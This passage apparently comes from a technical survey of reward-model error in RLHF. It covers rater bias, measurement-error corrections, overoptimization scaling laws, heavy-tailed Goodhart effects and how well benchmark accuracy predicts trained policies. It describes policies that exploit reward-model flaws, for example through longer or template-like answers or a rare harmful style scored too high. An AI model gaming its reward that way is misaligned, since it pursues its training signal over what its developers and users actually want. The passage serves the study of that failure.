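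Some errors that look systematic have the same effect as random ones. Suppose raters favour whichever response comes first, so they make no mistakes when the better response is first and err 20% of the time when it is second. If the order is random, this amounts to flipping 10% of labels at random. Even fairly heavy random noise can leave the overall trend intact. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit, after noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

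### Mistakes that follow a feature of the response

Now suppose raters prefer a confident tone. Response A's true reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so unbiased raters would choose A 62% of the time. B sounds more confident, and in a quarter of comparisons the rater picks it for that reason alone. The chance of choosing A falls to 0.75 × 62%, or 47%, and the reward model learns a gap of −0.13. The table compares this with flipping a quarter of the labels at random.

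| Labels | Share of labels changed | Learned gap between A and B | How often the policy gives A instead of B at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0.50 | 88% |
| Random flips | 25% | 0.25 | 73% |
| Preference for confident tone | 16% | −0.13 | 37% |

The tone error changes fewer labels but does more damage, because all its changes favour the same response. More labels would only make the reward model more likely to rank B first. Tone is also visible in the text, so a neural network can learn to reward it in responses to other prompts. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. If the two models write in recognisably different styles, that annotator's labels would train the reward model to score responses by style.

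Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a source of such errors that could affect many raters at once. They note that some data labellers read large volumes of violent or abusive material with little support, and suggest that sustained strain might lead raters to prefer responses that validate a user's feelings immediately and without reservation over responses that move on to advice. The strain could carry over from safety labelling that the same workers do, or come from distressing prompts in the comparison task itself.

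They follow the effect through training with a simple model. Raters under strain supply a share f of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating response by δ. The overall chance then rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it goes from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the validating response an advantage of

log(0.53 / 0.47) − log(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.12

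The optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by exp(0.12β), which is about 1.1 at β = 1, 1.6 at β = 4 and 3.3 at β = 10. The same three points have a larger effect when raters already lean strongly one way, because log-odds change faster near the ends of the scale. A rise from 90% to 93% adds 0.39 to the gap.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make correlated errors. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. This makes the average preference harder to estimate, but the three-point shift would persist even if every rater worked independently. A test on held-out labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the shift either, because those labels would have the same bias.

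The values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare responses for RLHF. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore present rater state bias as a hypothesis and propose a test. An auditor would give a model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure features such as how early the response validates the user's feelings. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be concentrated in answers to distressed users, whereas general training for warmth should make every answer warmer.

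The audit could find this pattern without identifying its cause. For example, a company might have deliberately trained its model to validate distressed users. To attribute the pattern to raters, researchers would need records of individual raters' work or experiments that vary the raters' conditions. The planned pilot uses three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3, and would test only whether the measurements work.

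### When the assumed model of the human is wrong

In all these examples, the reward model relies on an assumption about how people turn quality into choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small mistake in that assumption can distort the reward. The paper studies rewards inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but it makes a similar assumption that people are more likely to choose better options.

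Small errors in a model of human behaviour can provably cause large errors in the inferred reward. When the possible actions form a continuum, then for any dataset there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has one parameter, θ. Low values of θ favour numbers near 0 and high values favour numbers near 1. The learner sees a single pick close to 1 and infers a high θ. But this person has a quirk. If θ is below 0.001, they give a billion times the usual weight to numbers in a tiny window around that pick. If the window is narrow enough, the quirk hardly affects their behaviour overall, but it makes this pick overwhelming evidence that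 θ is near 0.

The quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall, and Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result for cases in which the log-probability of a choice curves downwards everywhere as the reward's parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

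where the KL divergence is an average over the situations that the person encounters. Roughly, the condition says that if raising a parameter has made a choice less likely, raising it further can't make that choice more likely again. The quirk in the example breaks this rule.

The three-point shift from rater strain can be used to check the bound. The KL divergence between a 53:47 choice and a 50:50 one is 0.0018, and c is about 0.25 for a comparison of nearly equal responses. The squared error is therefore at most 0.0144, and the square root of that is the 0.12 found above. In this well-behaved case, a small error in modelling the human leads to a small error in the reward, but the policy's odds still depend on that error multiplied by β.

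Hong and colleagues found similarly stable behaviour in simulated mazes and a moon-landing game. In one test, they recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards how these people played. The unknown reward in these tasks was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A neural reward model can't satisfy the curvature condition in its weights, because many different weights give identical scores, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

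### What the standard corrections need

The simplest correction is to collect repeat ratings and see how much they vary. If the errors are random and independent, the variation shows how large they are. If every pair in the InstructGPT data had a clear right answer and raters erred independently, the 72.6% agreement reported earlier would imply that each rater was wrong about 16% of the time. But agreement could also be low because many pairs were close, or high because raters shared a bias. The National Cancer Institute warns that repeats can't reveal systematic bias, which is present in every repetition.

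To find systematic bias, researchers need a validation subsample for which they also have the true values or an unbiased reference. For a reward model, specialists might check a few hundred of the compared answers against sources. The specialists must be free of the bias in question, and their sample must resemble the data being corrected. The second requirement is hard to meet during training, which changes the responses. If the true rewards have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. Once training has made the responses more alike and reduced the variance of the true rewards to 1, reliability is 0.5, even though the raters are no worse.

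Regression calibration is probably the most common way to use such information. It replaces each measurement with the expected true value given that measurement, which for a single variable has the same effect as dividing the flattened slope by λ. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) relates blood pressure in pregnant women to creatinine, a marker of kidney function. With a single pressure reading, whose reliability was 0.6, the estimated rise in creatinine was 1.18 units for every 10 mmHg. Regression calibration raised the estimate to 2.04 but widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

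Regression calibration pulls each reward score towards the average and turns classical error into something close to Berkson error. If all responses to a prompt have the same reliability, this has the same effect as lowering β. Calibration changes the ranking of responses only when their reliability differs. Suppose the average score is 4, and one kind of response scores 6 with a reliability of 0.3 while another scores 5 with a reliability of 0.9. The calibrated scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second kind now ranks higher.

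Simulation-extrapolation corrects for measurement error by adding more error and tracking how the estimate changes. The researcher adds noise to the measurements, typically at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, and refits the model about 100 times at each level. The estimated effect shrinks as noise increases. The researcher fits a curve to the results and extends it back to zero measurement error to get the corrected estimate, which was 1.67 for the blood-pressure study. The method tends to correct too little because the usual curves don't bend enough. At a reliability of 0.6, a quadratic curve recovers about 85% of the true slope. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations, the method had a median bias of −19.0%, compared with 0.8% for regression calibration.

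A developer who knows the flip rate, ε, can similarly recover the true preference probability from the observed one, q, as (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Both methods require knowing the size of the error, either from repeated ratings or from outside knowledge. When the reward gap is large, a small mistake in the assumed flip rate can greatly change the result. With a true gap of 4 and a true flip rate of 10%, assuming 5% gives a corrected gap of 2.6, and assuming 11% gives 5.2. Assuming 12% gives a probability above 1.

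The usual correction for measurement error can also fail when a system acts on the noisy measure. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, give the example of a health app that decides when to intervene by predicting whether its user is stressed. The usual correction subtracts the known error variance from the variance of the measurements. But because the app chooses each action using the noisy prediction, the errors on the occasions when it took a given action are not typical, and the subtraction gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Guo and colleagues fix this by weighting each occasion by the inverse of the probability of the action taken. They still assume that the errors average zero before the app selects on them, and that their variance is known or can be estimated. Training a policy on reward scores also favours responses that the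 reward model overrates, so an error variance measured before training may not describe the responses that training makes common.

Regression calibration fails when error is differential. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes two methods that can allow for differential error, moment reconstruction and multiple imputation. Both estimate the true values separately for each outcome group. But using them requires information about how the bias differs between the groups, which repeat measurements don't provide.

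In the confident-tone example, raters chose A 47% of the time because A was better but B sounded more confident. They would also have chosen A 47% of the time if B had been slightly better and tone had played no part. Repeat ratings would look the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish them from the labels alone. A validation subsample can distinguish them, but only if it includes confident and unconfident answers and the reference judges ignore tone. The developer also has to check whether the raters' errors vary with tone, because a correction for the average error rate would leave B ahead.

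Where no such sample exists, Keogh and White recommend a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under a range of assumed biases. For a reward model, the developer can calculate how biased raters would have to be for two equally good responses to produce the observed gap in reward. For a gap of 0.12, raters would have to choose one response 53% of the time instead of 50%. For a gap of 2, they would have to choose it 88% of the time.

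## Experiments in which a larger model plays the human

Researchers studying what training does to a reward model's errors need the true reward of every response that the policy might produce, and people can't label that many. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores, the gold reward, as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to predict which of two responses had the higher gold reward. Then they optimised against a small model's scores and tracked the gold reward.

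The gold model can score any response, so researchers can calculate the reward error exactly, even for responses that appear only late in training. They also control the labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as better. This rules out rater mistakes, so if the gold reward falls, the cause must be what the small model learned from correct labels.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the largest training set contained 90,000 comparisons. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and used the standard deviation of the gold scores as the unit.

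### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues optimised for the learned reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a penalty for drift. The other was best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The policy writes n responses, and the one with the highest learned reward is kept. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 significantly improved human ratings.

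The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Let u be a response's percentile by learned reward. Selection multiplies the response's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.6 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The argument assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound.

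With both methods the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and G for the average gain in gold reward. These curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: G = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(a − b log d)

The constant b controls how strongly the curve bends. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

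Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, chosen using data for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

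Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous step. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other.

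### The effects of size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and only b fell as size increased. A larger reward model therefore did little for the early gains in reinforcement learning, but the policy could be trained further before the reward model's errors began to make it worse.

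More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Averaged over sizes, models trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Training four times on the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between learned and gold reward was about the same. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence about much more capable policies, which might exploit errors that these two did not.

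The result for the KL penalty is more troubling, because developers rely on the penalty to limit the damage from reward errors. In these experiments, adding a penalty raised the learned reward at any given KL, as the theory of the optimal policy predicts, but didn't raise the gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping, limiting only how far the policy moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

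Collecting new comparisons during training could raise the curve. Suppose that developers refit the reward model k times, that each round covers a distance d/k, and that a and b stay the same. Adding up the rounds gives

G = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This scaling can't hold for large k, because the formula fails over very short distances, and Gao and colleagues offer it only as a rough analysis.

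Policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, show a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. When they allowed a large drift, policies often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine its exact form.

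### Why the true reward falls

The simplest model of reward error doesn't predict any fall in true reward. In this model, the true reward h and the error e are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned reward r = h + e then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest learned reward among 100 responses averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. True reward and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the selected response has an average true reward of only 1.77. Selecting on the true reward would have given 2.51.

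Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, liken this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The table extends the calculation to other values of n. Its last column adds a fault that raises the score of one response in 10,000 by 20, regardless of the response's quality.

| Responses drawn | Winner's learned reward | Winner's true reward | True reward if selection were perfect | Winner's true reward with rare faults |
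|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

With a reliability ratio of one half and no faults, half of the apparent gain is real however large n becomes. Such noise never lowers the true reward, so something else must have bent the measured curves downwards, as Gao and colleagues point out.

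The faults change the shape of the curve. They hardly matter in a sample of 100, but a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty response, and a faulty response always scores highest. Because faults are unrelated to quality, the top-scoring response in such a sample is often of ordinary quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a smoother version of this problem, in which the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces responses with such errors 1% of the time raises its average learned reward by about 15, at a KL of only 0.15. It could get the same gain at a KL of 0.0003 by producing errors above a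 million once in 100,000 responses. In both cases nearly all its responses are unchanged, so its true reward hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. A KL penalty can't rule them out, since their KL is close to zero. If the errors were normally distributed, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would take a KL of about 5,000. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

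To find out which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models to score random strings of text, and the larger of the two to score ordinary outputs from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL of about 13 and raise the average learned reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might do better, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed.

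If heavy tails didn't cause the declines that Gao and colleagues saw, the likely cause is error that depends on a response's quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true reward is normal with variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Although this error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, the average true reward falls as the score threshold rises, from 0.74 among responses that score at least 1 to 0.57 for at least 2 and 0.34 for at least 3. Nearly all the responses in the last group are mediocre ones with a large positive error, because excellent responses are rarer.

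Gao and colleagues favour a related explanation, which is that the training data has poor coverage. Longer answers may usually be better in that data, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at which point extra length stops helping or makes the answer worse.

A developer can easily find the peak in true reward under best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it can't change direction more than once. This is correct if the average true reward, as a function of the learned reward, itself changes direction at most once, but it isn't correct for every reward. Suppose that responses between the 80th and 95th percentiles of learned reward, and those in the top 0.01%, have a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. The average true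 reward is then 0.15 for a single response, 0.50 for the best of 8, 0.02 for the best of 100 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simplified model and test it with a larger gold model.

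In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come, and the policy may move a KL of at most K from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Then

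average gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, and the smaller bound applies. One bound comes from the KL budget. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the average of t·h under the new policy to the KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t·h) under the old one. With the average reward set to zero, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

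The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In the best-of-100 example, the KL of 3.6 limits the gain to 2.7, and perfect selection achieved 2.5.

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so the expected gain from any other response is zero. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and no policy can do better on average than picking the best of those. The highest of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N), so the average gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

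To show that policies can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With exact labels, this ranks all the responses, and the policy picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins gives nearly the same order, because the noise averages out over many comparisons. The gain is of order σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}.

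They conclude that the KL budget K used in training should grow like log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons then justify a budget larger by log 10, or 2.3, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates. The extra data raise the achievable gain only slightly. If M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the data limit the gain to 4.2σ, and ten times as much data raises that limit to 4.7σ.

The theory doesn't give the actual budget. In the same example, the upper bound stops rising at K = 8.7, while the guaranteed gain stops rising at K = 2.0, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. The theory also better explains why true reward levels off than why it falls. Its reward model gives each response the expected true reward given the data, so an unlabelled response gets an average score and further optimisation can't do harm. Real reward models extrapolate to unlabelled responses and can be badly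 wrong about them.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the learned reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised in two ways, by best-of-n and by weighting each response in proportion to exp(β × reward), which approximates the optimal policy directly. For each M they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation, and they fitted these values with a constant plus a multiple of one of four functions. The table shows the R² of some of these fits.

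| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly reject growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M, because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range. For the smallest reward model the difference was not significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger models with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

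These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the rule for setting K is supported mainly by the theory. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to locate each peak. A developer has no gold reward and would need fresh human judgements at several stages of optimisation to see where the true reward stops rising.

### How well the gold model represents people

The 2026 scaling tests train no policy; they select or reweight responses that the reference policy has already written. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million tries will probably be missing from a pool of 8,192, but training can make it common. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies using an LLM judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, which cost about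 20 times as much, graded the same responses to unfamiliar medical questions. The stronger judge's score for the main policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They accept that an error that changes with the policy could do this, so they checked the policy's responses. The responses had become more uniform and template-like, which supports the view that the decline is real.

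A gold model can be wrong about single responses too. In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 responses was an answer about a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge", so switching from the sponge to the pothole would count as an improvement in an experiment with this gold model. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design leaves out is the gap between labels and what people really want. They add that reward models may be correlated with one another, so a small model may predict a large one more easily than it would predict people.

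*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared simulated raters with real ones. When 16 crowdworkers supplied the labels and evaluations, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, so the decline doesn't occur only with gold models. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 13 different model-based raters and added label noise. But there was no decline when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the evaluations, even though that prompt agreed with the majority of human raters more often than an individual human did. The suggested reason is that GPT-4's verdicts were much more consistent than people's, and so easier for a reward model to learn. Inconsistent labels can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues saw declines with perfectly consistent ones. The choice of simulated rater can also change which method looks best. In the GPT-4 simulation, best-of-1024 was much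 better than PPO, whereas human raters gave PPO a win rate of 55% and best-of-1024 51%.

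## Reward models that test well and train badly

Developers rarely have a gold reward, so they test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. This takes much less work than training a policy on every candidate reward model and asking people to judge the results. But accuracy measures error only on responses already collected, and training moves the policy towards different ones.

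### What a low error guarantees

Fluri and colleagues prove one reassuring result and one worrying result about this problem. They measure error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over the data, divided by the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst, and counts only true reward, not drift. A data distribution is safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model whose average error is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

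The reassuring result is that if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, the distribution is safe once ε is small enough. An average can hide a large error only on a rare response, so a small enough average forces the reward model to be nearly right everywhere. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition, which for a single prompt comes down to

ε < L × p_min / √2

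where p_min is the probability of the rarest response in the data. The condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2 in general. For a language model this makes it useless in practice. If each word of a 100-word answer had a one-in-ten chance, the answer's probability would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the average error would have to be smaller still.

A reward model with a small, fixed average error can still produce a policy with high regret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. A refusal has a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer has a true reward of 0, but harmful answers come in 1,000 styles, such as different languages or, in Fluri's example, text with a cat emoji in place of every space. In the labelled data, 90% of responses are refusals and each harmful style makes up 0.01%. The reward model scores everything correctly except one harmful style, which it scores 1.1. Its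 average error is 1.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00011, yet the policy with the highest learned reward answers in that style every time and has a regret of 1.

The same construction works whenever some bad policy produces only responses that together make up less than ε of the data. Collecting different data may not help. However the developer divides the labels among the 1,000 styles, at least one style will make up no more than 0.1% of the data. If the developer tolerates an average error of 1%, a reward model could overrate that style by as much as 10 and still pass.

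A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, because the score a response needs to dominate the trained policy grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer. With β = 4 and the labelled data as the reference distribution, the harmful style needs a score of about 3.8, instead of 1.1, to make up 90% of the trained policy's responses. The average error is still only 0.0004. If the style were 100 times rarer, it would need a score of 5.0, and the average error would fall to 0.000005. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF itself, with comparisons drawn from the reference policy. It applies if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. The matching positive result is also weaker for regularised training, because a small enough error guarantees only that the trained policy will have less regret than the reference policy.

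They also found that, for training without a penalty, a data distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, so a developer would have to know the true reward to check the condition, and would then have no need for a reward model.

Fluri stresses that all of this is worst-case analysis. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model, and deep learning often does much better than the worst case. For example, a network that has learned to score harmful answers low in English and French will probably score them low in Italian too. Fluri offers the theorems as a possible explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) but leaves open how many real failures arise this way.

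### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the learned reward by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

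Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still differ widely. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model among the nine, and its average 1/rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Always ranking second would give 0.5, and picking a reward model at random would give 0.31.

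These were fairly easy conditions for accuracy to predict policy quality, because the reward models shared an architecture and differed mainly in how many of their labels had been randomly flipped. In practice, reward models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. *R-Align* (2026) trained two policies from the same starting model, each with a different reward model, and the two reward models were about equally accurate on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores tracked their quality overall, but a higher score didn't always mean a better policy, and how easily the reward model could be exploited mattered more. The policy trained on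 the smallest reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest.

If all reward error were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would be enough, because it would reveal the reliability ratio λ and so how much of the apparent gain from optimisation is real. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly would be

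accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√λ) / π

Accuracies of 75% and 85% correspond to λ values of 0.5 and about 0.8. Wen and colleagues compared their results with this relationship and found outliers. With one reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection, but with another it fell clearly for nearly all the learned rewards, including some as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, so these learned rewards must have had other kinds of error that didn't show up in their accuracy.

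Some tests predicted the outcome a little better. The next table gives rank correlations with policy quality for tests on new sets of responses.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, a measure of dependence, five responses | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

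Calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, predicted almost nothing about how well the trained policy performed. For a fixed number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking more responses per prompt takes more comparisons, and for a fixed number of comparisons the advantage faded quickly with best-of-n and was insignificant with PPO.

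Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses didn't consistently work best, despite the importance of coverage. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64 with responses from the model that the researchers went on to optimise and 0.70 with responses from an unrelated model, Vicuna. The quality of the responses mattered more. The best test for PPO measured whether the reward model could tell high-ranking responses from middling ones, while the best test for best-of-n used middling and poor ones. This makes sense if PPO pushes the policy further, because the reward model then has to choose among better responses, which are rare in samples from the policy before training.

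Accuracy also became steadily worse at predicting PPO results as Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Training on one type of prompt may affect answers to others. Best-of-n can't have this effect because it leaves the policy unchanged.

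### Errors that slow training down or speed it up

Accuracy also doesn't measure how quickly a policy learns from a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that a moderately accurate reward model can train a better policy than a more accurate one. A possible reason, based on another finding in the survey, is that a reward model that gives similar scores to all the policy's responses provides a weak training signal, even if it ranks them well.

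Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some errors even help. They analyse policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. The policy gives each response a number called a logit, and the response's probability is proportional to exp(logit). If the responses have no features in common, each logit changes at the rate

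d/dt logit(y) = p(y) (r(y) − E_p[r])

On the ideal path derived earlier, a response's log-probability changes at the rate r(y) − E_β[r], which doesn't depend on how common the response is. Here the factor p(y) makes common responses grow faster, so a response that is merely above average can crowd out a better but rarer one.

In their demonstration, Shang and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to the best response, 0.8 to a mediocre one and −1 to all others. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best response, 20% for the mediocre one and 1% for each of 79 bad ones, the average reward is −0.62. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the mediocre response's faster rise makes the best response lose about 4% of its probability per unit of time.

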